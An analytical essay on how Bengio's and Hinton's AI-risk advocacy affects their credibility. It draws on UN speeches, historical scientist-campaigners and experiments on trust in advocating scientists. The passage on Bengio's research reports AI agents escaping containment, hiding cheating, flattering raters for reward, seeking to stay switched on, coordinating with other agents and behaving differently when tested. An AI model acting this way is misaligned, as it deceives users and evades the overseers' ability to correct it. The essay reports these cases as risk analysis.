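Salvaggio cites the panel's definition of AI as evidence. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". The panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor people. Salvaggio thinks this makes AI look like a creature instead of a product, so readers forget to ask who built it and why. He connects this to Bengio's concern about systems that act in ways their designers don't expect.

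The criticism of the definition is fair. The case for linking it to Bengio is weaker, because the OECD removed "human-defined" in 2023, before the panel existed, and the panel's text represents a consensus of 40 experts. But readers who know what a chair campaigns for will look for signs of it in the committee's work, and can usually find some. This is a drawback of combining the roles, even when the chair has been scrupulous.

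Bengio seems aware of the problem. In his September essay, he explains that he writes that AI systems "seek" or "try" things as shorthand for the effects of training, and doesn't mean to excuse the companies that chose that training.

### The Security Council briefing

Bengio addressed the Security Council by video link in September 2025. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had listed him as a professor and LawZero's co-president. He returned a year later as co-chair of the UN panel, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke at that later meeting, which was the Council's first specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI.

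In 2025 he had already called for much more research on safe AI and for substantial government oversight, according to the United Nations record of that meeting. In 2026 he set out specific measures. In the text he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he asked for:

- licences for the most advanced AI, as for medicines, aircraft and nuclear power
- proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to release
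- compulsory liability insurance
- a shared system for reporting incidents.

This is open issue advocacy, but a diplomat who heard the panel's co-chair ask for licences might well assume that its 40 experts wanted them too.

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, also told the Council that AI could be catastrophic. Bengio later called their speeches "very similar to mine", but he could speak independently of the companies. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings of being a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He also made a point that Altman and Amodei were unlikely to make, disputing the companies' excuse that competition forces them to go fast: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

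ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put control of AI at the heart of the G20's discussions in 2027. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any new global governance structure. Miliband said the "tech leaders" were right to ask not to be left in charge of preventing disaster. An admission from people who make AI may therefore have impressed him more than a professor's testimony did, as it may have impressed Rishi Sunak in 2023.

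### What the research and the warnings do for each other

Bengio's research helps him explain what he is warning about. He told the Council that AI agents had escaped their containment and hidden their cheating. Twelve days earlier, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he had explained why they might do this. A model first picks up goals from the human writing it imitates. Developers then reward it for reaching correct answers, completing tasks, and pleasing human raters. It may learn to flatter people because doing so earns reward. As it gets better at completing tasks, it may also form the subgoals Hinton describes, such as staying switched on, and cooperate with other agents whose goals overlap with its own.

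He presents these as hypotheses that other researchers can test, for example by varying how much a model trains on each kind of reward and seeing which kinds of misbehaviour change. Testable hypotheses like these are more useful than the comparison with a five-year-old supervising an adult.

The research also lets him propose a solution. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year because his work pointed to a technical solution. He ended his UN speech with similar optimism. But most of LawZero's evidence was, and still is, theoretical, so his optimism is a founder's confidence in a method he hasn't yet built. The September essay raises the same difficulty, because it concludes that agents' behaviour could get worse unless developers rethink how they train them, and LawZero exists to offer an alternative.

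In return, public work gives Bengio access to the people who fund laboratories. Nobody can say how much his warnings, the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, and the merits of the proposal each contributed to the Canadian and German funding. In any case, LawZero's prospects now improve when governments are frightened. Bengio founded the laboratory because he was already frightened, so the money can't explain his original change of mind, though it could make him slower to change it back.

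### The letter to company staff

Bengio's letter *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* appeared in Transformer on 8 October 2026. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and "the ones who trained on my work". He repeats his admission that he once believed what suited his work, and suggests that some of them may be doing the same. He says safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with shipping the next model. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, on colleagues who accept that the race will happen and concentrate on their work. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders.

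Bengio then describes LawZero, its new government funding and a plan to raise billions more, and tries to recruit readers, writing that what "we and others like us lack is time, and people like you".

An unfriendly reader will see this as an attempt to recruit. LawZero was hiring quickly, and few people know more about controlling advanced AI than the safety staff of the companies that build it. LawZero needs those people, so its founder isn't well placed to judge whether they do more good where they are.

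In Bengio's defense, he names LawZero openly, and it is a non-profit with no shareholders. He also tells people where they could go after resigning, which is harder than telling them to resign. If he had left LawZero out, the obvious complaint would have been that he was asking others to give up their salaries and offering nothing in return.

Both readers are right about the facts, and Bengio's motives matter less than whether the advice is good. LawZero had room for perhaps 60 more people in the coming year, so most of those who took the advice would have to go elsewhere. Some researchers had already moved. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains moving from Anthropic to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI companies' systems. Benton left weeks before Bengio's letter, so it will be hard to tell whether the letter persuaded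 those who leave later.

Researchers who stay at a company can still warn publicly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned in September, important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Bengio's own plan also depends on people staying. A company deciding whether to put LawZero's guardrail on its agents will ask its safety team. If the team's most worried members have all gone to Montreal, LawZero may have a better guardrail but fewer customers. The advice is therefore best for someone whose employer ignores them and worst for someone with a real say in which safeguards the company uses.

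### Sherwood Rowland and the ozone layer

It is too early to tell whether Bengio's mix of research and public warning has worked, but the results are known for some other scientists who tried both. The most successful was probably Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine.

In 1974 Rowland and Mario Molina, a young researcher in his laboratory, worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that nothing destroys them near the ground. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms (Cl). Each atom then attacks ozone (O₃), which protects people from that same light:

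Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

That September, Rowland and Molina called publicly for an end to the release of CFCs. Rowland spent much of the next 13 years testifying and giving interviews, but he also kept doing research, some of which hurt his case. In 1976 his group reported that the compound chlorine nitrate tied up more chlorine than anyone had assumed, which lowered the predicted damage just as the US National Academy of Sciences was finishing a review. Publishing this was awkward for a campaigner, but it gave people good reason to believe him afterwards. In 1986 he, Susan Solomon and two colleagues proposed that reactions of chlorine nitrate on icy clouds helped to explain the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

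He lost some standing because of the campaign. Industry figures attacked him, and one suggested that the KGB was behind the criticism of CFCs. For about a decade, few American chemistry departments invited him to lecture. But he kept his professorship and his laboratory, and the Academy elected him a member in 1978, while the dispute was still going on. The disapproval came mainly from chemists with ties to industry, and atmospheric scientists continued to work with him.

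In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production, and later to end it. Rowland, Molina and Paul Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry, and the prize committee credited them with helping to save people from a catastrophe. Histories of the treaty also credit others. In *Ozone Diplomacy*, Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, gives much of the credit to the UN's environment programme and to American pressure. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, Edward Parson stresses the official assessments that settled which scientific claims negotiators could rely on. Other groups were already studying chlorine in the stratosphere in 1974, so someone else would probably have made Rowland and Molina's discovery within a few years, but Rowland's persistence afterwards may have been harder to replace.

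### Joseph Rotblat and the bomb

Joseph Rotblat did what Bengio asks of company staff. A Polish physicist working in Britain, he joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he left. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

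His departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested a bomb the following July. His later work mattered much more. He moved into medical physics and around 1950 became a professor at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, where he studied how radiation harms living things.

This work made Rotblat a better critic of nuclear weapons. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. His training let him deduce from Japanese measurements of the ash that much of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium, so it produced far more fallout than the public had been led to think. In 1955 he chaired the press conference at which Bertrand Russell launched a manifesto against nuclear war, signed by Albert Einstein and other scientists. Two years later he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War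 could talk in private.

Rotblat ran Pugwash for its first 16 years while holding his hospital chair, so he mainly gave up time. Some British officials treated the meetings as a communist front. The Royal Society elected him a fellow only in 1995, when he was 86. His Pugwash work may have delayed his election, but so may his move from nuclear physics to medical physics, a less glamorous field.

He and Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. Historians generally credit the conferences with contributing to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that such contacts also changed Soviet policy. The size of Rotblat's contribution is uncertain, because governments had strong reasons of their own to avoid nuclear war, especially after the Cuban missile crisis.

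Pugwash was closer to quiet diplomacy than to public warning. AI has a small equivalent in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Bengio, Russell and leading Chinese computer scientists such as Andrew Yao have met since 2023.

### James Hansen and global warming

James Hansen ran a NASA institute in New York that studied the climate. On 23 June 1988, during a hot, very dry summer, he told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the world was warming and that the warming wasn't a natural fluctuation.

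Hansen's group had compiled a global temperature record, and that summer it published warming forecasts for three levels of future emissions, which others could later check. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues did so in 2019 and found that the middle forecast had predicted too much warming, mostly because Hansen had assumed that more greenhouse gas would enter the air than actually did. Part of that error came from CFCs, which are also greenhouse gases and which Rowland had helped to get restricted.

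Hansen suffered more for speaking out than Rowland did. By his account, the Department of Energy withdrew promised funding after newspapers covered his work in 1981, and he had to let five people go. In 1989 the White House budget office altered his written testimony to make it sound less certain. The same year *Science* ran an article headlined "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat", about colleagues who agreed the danger was real but thought he had claimed more than anyone could yet prove. In 2006 he complained that NASA's press office was trying to control what he said, and the agency's inspector general later found that the office had played down climate research.

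He left NASA in 2013, aged 72, partly to join lawsuits against the federal government. He has kept publishing research at Columbia University, including papers that predict faster warming and sea-level rise than most of his colleagues expect.

Historians credit the 1988 testimony with making global warming a political issue in the United States, but not with much policy. UN bodies were already setting up the international climate panel that began work that year, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1988.

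### Where the comparison with AI fails

Other people could measure the mechanism Rowland proposed. Instruments on balloons and aircraft found the ClO from his two reactions in the stratosphere, and ground stations could measure how much ozone was missing. The Academy's estimate of the eventual loss went from about 7% in 1976 to over 16% in 1979, then down to between 2% and 4% in 1984, but everyone agreed on the quantity they were trying to estimate. There is no such quantity for loss of control over AI. The nearest thing is a growing list of incidents, which doesn't show how fast the danger is rising. Some AI models also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test, a problem that didn't arise in measuring ozone.

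He also wanted to get rid of chemicals that could be replaced. CFCs made up about 2% of the sales of DuPont, the largest producer, and other gases could do most of the same jobs. AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has too many uses for any single substitute. Hansen could also measure the problem he warned about, but its main cause was the world's energy supply, and decades of warnings haven't produced anything like the Montreal treaty. Two cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that having a good substitute may matter more than giving a better warning.

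Scientist AI could be seen as an attempt to invent a substitute, like those that replaced ozone-depleting CFCs. The order of events in the ozone case isn't encouraging for a laboratory that hopes to persuade companies by building something good. DuPont began looking for alternatives to CFCs in the 1970s, cut that work back around 1980 when new rules began to look unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when it expected a treaty.

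## What experiments show about advocacy and trust in scientists

Sherwood Rowland and James Hansen both suffered for speaking out, but it's hard to tell from their careers how much of this was due to advocacy itself. Rowland's critics included companies that sold CFCs, and some of Hansen's colleagues thought he had claimed too much. Experiments can isolate the effect of advocacy. Researchers invent a scientist, show people one version who only explains the evidence and another who argues for a position, and ask how much they trust each.

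Most of these experiments are about climate scientists, but they are still the best evidence on how campaigning affects the credibility of someone like Hinton or Bengio.

### Arguing for a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known experiment in 2017. They showed 1,235 American adults a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts in which he promoted an interview about his work. A co-author describes the posts in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation. In the mildest post, Wilson discussed recent evidence. In others, he described the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without naming a policy, or argued for a particular one.

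Five of the six posts did not noticeably harm the scientist's credibility, including one that argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

The likely reason is that nuclear power divides people who agree about the climate, so a reader could accept what Wilson said about global warming and still dislike his remedy. Another possible reason is that reactors are outside a climate scientist's expertise. One post can't separate these explanations, but other evidence favours the first. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility when they suggested education campaigns in newspaper articles, but not when they recommended regulation. Climate scientists aren't experts on education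 campaigns either, so expertise can't easily explain the difference.

Kotcher's result is weaker evidence that advocacy is safe for a scientist's credibility than it sounds. Only about 206 people read each post, so the study had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a loss of 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). Thürmer and colleagues later found a loss of about that size for a scientist who goes to rallies. Kotcher's participants also rated all of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment didn't test partisan statements. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything. According to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings in a commentary but warned that scientists shouldn't take them as "a green light" to say anything they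 liked.

People support advocacy by scientists more when the question doesn't name a particular policy. In a study published in 2021, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 900 people in Germany and the United States. According to Scientific American's *The Public Wants Scientists to Be More Involved in Policy Debates*, 70% of the Germans and 74% of the Americans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. When the question named a carbon tax, support dropped to 51% and 62%. Most people didn't want climate scientists to join political protests.

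The Americans in the survey supported advocacy more than the American scientists did, 59% of whom approved. Respondents thought an advocate would be no less honest and more concerned with society's interests, but less objective. People might like and believe a scientist who advocates but check her claims more carefully.

### A professor's advice about gardens

The Dutch experiment by van Sebille and colleagues found that advocacy can help. In January 2025, 996 people read a short article, attributed to a fictional professor of ecology and climate, about the climate benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he answered a question with facts, like Pielke's science arbiter. In the other he was an issue advocate, who told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own.

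Readers rated the professor on nine qualities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Both versions scored above 5, and the advocate scored roughly a sixth of a point higher. His biggest gain was in seeming sensitive. His ratings for expertise and competence didn't change significantly.

This case strongly favored the advocate, because few people object to plants and the professor was asking for something cheap that he had done himself. The advocacy version was also more personal, so readers may have liked the story about his garden more than the advice. Even under these favorable conditions, readers who cared little about climate change rated the advocate slightly lower than the neutral professor, while those who cared a lot rated him higher.

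Advocacy also didn't make more readers feel called to do something about their own gardens. The study put this question only to readers who had a garden, so it compared fewer people and could have missed a small effect. But the professor was only asking people to lift some tiles. If his extra credibility didn't help with that, it may not help much with a demand for new laws.

### Marches and arrests

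Scientists who protest take a bigger risk, and two recent American studies seem to disagree about what it costs them.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (*Out of the labs and into the streets*, *Royal Society Open Science*, 2025) showed 2,856 people a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions only ordinary citizens were involved, while in others an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, either endorsed the protest or joined it.

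Fraser's involvement did not reduce trust in environmental scientists generally. The data were 38 times as likely if it made no difference as if it made some. The evidence that joining made no difference to trust in Fraser himself was much weaker, with a ratio of less than 2, and if anything people trusted him slightly more when he joined. His involvement also had no effect on support for drilling, or on how much of a possible $100 prize people offered to environmental groups.

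Thürmer and colleagues found that people think slightly less of scientists who engage in activism. In their first study, 491 people each read two profiles of environmental scientists. One scientist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public talks and interviews "as a neutral expert". People rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.65) and slightly more hypocritical. They agreed with the two scientists about equally, so the activist's lower ratings didn't make the message less persuasive.

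In the second study, 636 people compared a scientist whom police had arrested for blocking trains with one who taught and organised lectures. The differences were much bigger:

- People put their confidence in the activist's findings at 6.7 out of 10, against 8.2 for the other scientist.
- Their trust in the activist's expertise was 5.4 out of 7, against 6.2.
- They were less inclined to act on the activist's research, at 6.3 out of 10 against 7.0.
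- They also trusted other scientists in the activist's field a little less, at 5.1 out of 7 against 5.5.

The two teams made different comparisons. Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who endorsed it, both of whom had taken a side. Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist scientist with one who did no campaigning. Thürmer and colleagues took their description of the arrested scientist from a 2024 experiment by Friedman, which had found no loss of credibility among American students. The arrested scientist received similar ratings in both experiments, but in Thürmer's the scientist who did no campaigning scored far higher. The arrested scientist had probably lost credibility in Friedman's experiment too, but it included no such scientist for comparison.

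That doesn't explain why the studies disagree about trust in the whole field, because Dablander and colleagues did have a comparison group for that question. Thürmer's design may exaggerate how much trust a scientist loses through activism. Each person read about both scientists, which makes the contrast hard to miss. The scientist who wasn't an activist spent that time teaching and giving students "evidence-based information", so some of the gap may come from people trusting a good teacher more.

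Activism reduced scientists' credibility most among people with little trust in science, the people a campaign most needs to persuade. It may still have benefits that credibility ratings don't measure. Students in Friedman's study worried more about climate change after reading about an activist scientist, and they worried most when the scientist had been arrested. Thürmer and colleagues point out that disruption can also attract news coverage.

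### Taking a party's side

The clearest losses come from party politics. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, used real tweets to create profiles of fictional academics, and had 1,700 Americans rate them. They then repeated the experiment with another 2,000 and got the same main results. The first group's ratings, compared with those for a politically neutral scientist, were:

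| Scientist's posts | Loss of credibility | Loss of willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

The penalty grew with the strength of the posts on both sides, but much faster for Republican scientists. Trust also depended on the respondent's own party. Democrats trusted Democratic scientists about as much as neutral ones, and Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. So a scientist who takes a side loses trust mostly among people on the other side.

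Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 135 journalists, many of them liberal. They rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones but Democratic scientists only 5% less, and the 5% difference is too small to be reliable in a sample of that size. A left-leaning scientist who relies on the press to spread a warning may therefore keep getting interviews after many Republicans have stopped listening, and may not notice that they have.

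In another task, Alabrese and colleagues found that Republicans trusted economists less for sharing research with left-leaning conclusions, even when the economists did not signal their own politics. Trust fell more when the economists also signalled left-leaning politics, and less when they signalled right-leaning politics.

A journal's endorsement had similar effects. *Nature* backed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following year, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang ran an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, in which some saw the endorsement and the rest read about a redesign of the journal's website. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, asked for fewer of its articles about Covid vaccines, and trusted scientists in general a little less. Biden supporters hardly changed their minds, and there was little sign that the endorsement affected anyone's view of the candidates.

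*Nature*'s endorsement of a candidate reduced readership of its medical information and apparently won no votes. People may expect more neutrality from a journal than from an individual scientist, so the result doesn't show how much a professor would lose by making one.

### Where warnings about AI fit

The experiments' results conflict less when they are grouped by what the scientists did. Scientists lose little trust, and can gain some, when they give advice close to their own subject. They lose more when they take a position on a contested policy, and when they speak for or against a party, they lose the trust of people on the other side.

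Someone who warns about AI can do all of these in one interview. When Hinton explains how copies of a model pool what they learn, he is speaking within his expertise. His call for safety approval before release is a policy proposal, but it probably doesn't divide people as nuclear power does, since majorities of both parties already think AI is developing too fast. A ban on superintelligence is more contentious. His remarks about Donald Trump are comparable to the partisan tweets, and listeners' opinions of those remarks may affect how they judge everything else he says.

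Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who thought it more acceptable to give opinions within their expertise than outside it. They expected a small gain in reputation from the first and a mild loss from the second. They also overestimated how much credibility scientists lose by expressing political views, which may keep some of them quieter than they need to be.

### Saying openly that one is there to warn

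Anna Rabinovich and colleagues found in 2012 that people trusted scientists less when the scientists used a persuasive tone instead of an informative one. According to van Sebille and colleagues, trust fell because what people heard didn't match what they expected of the speaker. It didn't fall when the scientist was open about the motive.

This makes sense if people use surprises to judge honesty. Someone who expects a report on the evidence and hears a plea for action may wonder what else the speaker is hiding. If the speaker has already said that the aim is to persuade, the plea doesn't reveal a hidden motive.

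Hinton should benefit from this, because he regularly tells interviewers that his mission is to warn people. Bengio is at more risk when he moves between chairing a panel and campaigning, since an audience that came for the panel's findings may feel misled by a list of demands. The result supports Pielke's advice that scientists should be open about which role they are in.

Openness about advocacy has limits. Many people learn of Hinton's views through a headline about a Nobel Prize winner, and may expect a scientific finding even though he has told the interviewer otherwise. Openness also protects a speaker's reputation for honesty more than for objectivity. A listener who believes that Hinton sincerely wants to warn people may, for that reason, suspect him of choosing the most frightening examples.

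Scientists' behaviour can affect trust as much as their declarations. Van Sebille and colleagues cite experiments by Attari and colleagues in which people found climate scientists much less credible after learning that they used a lot of energy themselves, and were less willing to support the policies they recommended. The AI equivalent would be warning about the technology while building it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic do this, and an unsympathetic listener might say that Bengio's laboratory does too. Hinton is harder to accuse of it because he left Google. Giving up research could therefore make a scientist seem more sincere, though also less expert.

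### Trust in AI scientists

AI scientists start from a worse position than the climate scientists in these experiments. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, each of more than 1,500 American adults. People rated each group from 1 to 5, with higher scores always more favourable:

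| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

People doubt AI scientists' honesty, values and caution more than their competence. The gap between AI scientists and scientists in general is more than twice as large for trustworthiness as for competence. AI scientists score worst on unintended consequences, which Hinton and Bengio also warn about. So a scientist who admits that the field may have created a danger is telling people something they already suspect. The admission might win their trust or confirm their low opinion of the whole profession.

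A simpler survey question produced similar results. In February 2024, 46% of Americans had at least a moderate amount of trust in AI scientists to act in the interest of people like them (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2024). *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that in the same month the figure was 72% for scientists in general, 52% for journalists and 37% for business leaders. The figure for scientists in general was still 70% in February 2026, so the public hadn't turned against science as a whole.

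"AI scientist" could mean a professor who studies AI or an engineer who builds it for a company, and the difference seems to matter a lot for public trust. In a 2026 King's College London survey of 4,262 British adults, 63% rated their trust in scientists at least 7 out of 10, but only 34% had high trust in scientists at private companies, according to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026). Trust depended less on how expert people thought scientists were than on whether they felt scientists were on their side.

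Surveys about AI fit this pattern. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that Americans trust independent scientists but not chief executives. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that AI researchers at universities and non-profits were among the sources people trust for guidance on AI safety, although one person in five trusted nobody. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and commissioned the survey, but its result resembles the others. Hinton, who has left his company, and Bengio, who runs a non-profit, are probably both better placed to be trusted than the average "AI scientist" in the Annenberg surveys.

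Another advantage is that opinions of AI scientists don't yet follow party lines very closely. On the 5-point scale, Walter and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points on AI scientists in 2025, compared with 0.85 on scientists in general and 1.32 on climate scientists in 2023. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says AI has not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that AI isn't a polarised issue, though Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

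Scientists who warn about AI can therefore still get people in both parties to listen, which climate scientists mostly can't. As a result, the AI scientists have more to lose from party politics.

### The missing experiment

None of the experiments on advocacy described here varies whether the advocate still does research. Dr Wilson promotes his work, the Dutch author is a professor, and both of Thürmer's scientists have been researchers for at least a decade. Alabrese and colleagues varied the academics' seniority and institution, and found that people trusted senior academics and those at highly ranked institutions more. That is encouraging for a retired Nobel Prize winner, but it doesn't show whether having stopped research affects trust. The experiments are more informative about Bengio, who campaigns while running a laboratory, than about Hinton, who has mostly stopped research.

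An experiment to fill the gap would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could invent an AI scientist aged 70 with a famous prize and a long career at a university, and give each participant one of three biographies:

- The scientist stopped doing research three years ago and now spends the time warning people about AI.
- The scientist warns people about AI and runs a research group that works on keeping it under control.
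- The scientist warns people about AI, with no mention of current research.

Each participant would also read one of two short articles. Both would give the same explanation of how people might lose control of AI, but only one would also argue that governments should require safety approval before release. Three biographies and two articles make six groups. The scientist's age and prizes and the explanation of the danger would be the same in all six groups, so differences between them would come from the biography or the policy argument.

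Participants would rate the scientist's competence, honesty and goodwill separately, because doing research might affect only the competence rating. They would also say how likely they think loss of control is and whether they support the policy. Since people can approve of a speaker and do nothing, the researchers should give them a chance to act, such as by sending a message to their senator or giving away part of a bonus. The researchers should record each person's political party and views of AI at the start, and ask about beliefs again a month later.

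The most important question is whether arguing for a policy reduces trust in a retired scientist more than in an active one. Answering it means comparing two differences, which takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of trust of 0.15 standard deviations, the study would need about 1,400 people in each group, or 8,400 altogether. Paying them would take very little money for an organisation deciding whom to send to a parliament. Thürmer and colleagues paid their second group of participants about $2 each, and at that rate the payments would come to about $17,000, plus the survey company's fees.

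One of the biographies doesn't mention research because most people who hear Hinton probably don't know whether he still does any. If people trusted the scientist in that biography as much as the active one, but trusted the retired one less, then giving up research would reduce trust in a scientist like Hinton mainly when someone, such as a critic in a debate, pointed it out.

The study would still leave out other scientists. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, reports a concern that colleagues will doubt a campaigning scientist's ability to produce objective knowledge. Few experiments have tested whether colleagues react this way.

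Researchers could test this by sending AI specialists a short technical argument about loss of control, with one of the same three biographies attached. The specialists would look for errors, rate the argument and say whether they would work on the problem. They can check the argument themselves, so the biography should make no difference. They would be judging the author instead of the argument if they rated it lower when its author had retired.

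## Disputes over Hinton's authority

Geoffrey Hinton's critics have criticized his forecasts, his expertise and his politics. They rarely mention that he has stopped doing research, and most of their objections would be just as strong if he hadn't.

### The radiology forecast

Hinton made his most famous bad forecast in 2016, when he was still an active researcher. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a machine learning conference in Toronto, in a remark recorded on video. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, another well-known AI researcher, and that nobody objected.

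AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, slightly outpacing population growth. Training positions rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. By then, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports, the average radiologist earned $571,000 a year and hospitals still couldn't find enough of them.

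Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise and was partly right, since radiologists now use AI a lot. But most of the systems look for one condition in one type of image, and diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. The advice depended on how hospitals work, which Hinton didn't know.

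In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (summarized in AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He went further in a June 2026 podcast interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, saying, "I was way early because I didn't understand enough." He said he had been mistaken because doctors order more scans when scans get cheaper to read, and because his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who didn't much like people and had found a job that consisted of interpreting scans.

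He also remembered making the remark in a lecture at a hospital, not in public. He seems to have done both, because in the Toronto video he mentions that it hadn't gone down well at a hospital.

Calling Hinton's prediction about radiologists "early" may be too generous. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models the job task by task, finds that for at least another five years, growth in scanning will probably cancel out the time AI saves.

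Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists could have done more harm than his prediction. A doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such forecasts. If American hospitals had followed the advice, they would have turned away about 1,200 trainees a year. Training takes at least five years, so the country would now have roughly 6,000 fewer radiologists, about a sixth of the total.

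Hinton has partly learned from the mistake. He now asks whether demand for a service will grow as it gets cheaper, and thinks call-centre staff are in trouble because people won't complain more when handling complaints gets cheaper. In August 2026 he predicted mass unemployment, but said of the world ten years from now, "We have no idea what's going to happen" (Fore (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*).

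Hinton was a working researcher when he made the forecast, and the working researchers beside him did not object, so the mistake had nothing to do with retirement. It is a good reason to doubt him when he moves from what AI can do to what society will do about it. But it does not show that he always exaggerates, because he has also underestimated AI progress. Until 2023 he thought AI smarter than people was decades away, and progress since then has been faster than he expected.

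### "Enough predictions"

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, brought up the radiologists in September 2026, when the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of the danger. Constantin reports that Huang replied, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." He also said that Hinton's 10% estimate was "not grounded on science", and that scaring young people about their job prospects might put them off going to college (Scribner 2026, in *Enough predictions*).

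Some of Hinton's predictions have been right. He spent decades predicting that neural networks would work when most of the field thought they wouldn't, and a 2012 network proved his point.

Hinton answered in the Guardian three weeks later that he was only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would get on a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents talking to each other as science fiction, but that "it's all happened."

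The bus comparison is a good answer to people who think a danger must be likely to matter. It answers Huang less well, because he questioned where the 10% comes from. A passenger should take that figure very seriously from a mechanic who has just inspected the brakes, and less seriously from another passenger with a bad feeling. The comparison also makes the choice look easier than it is. Someone who skips a bus can take the next one, but a country that gives up advanced AI loses its benefits, and other countries may build it anyway.

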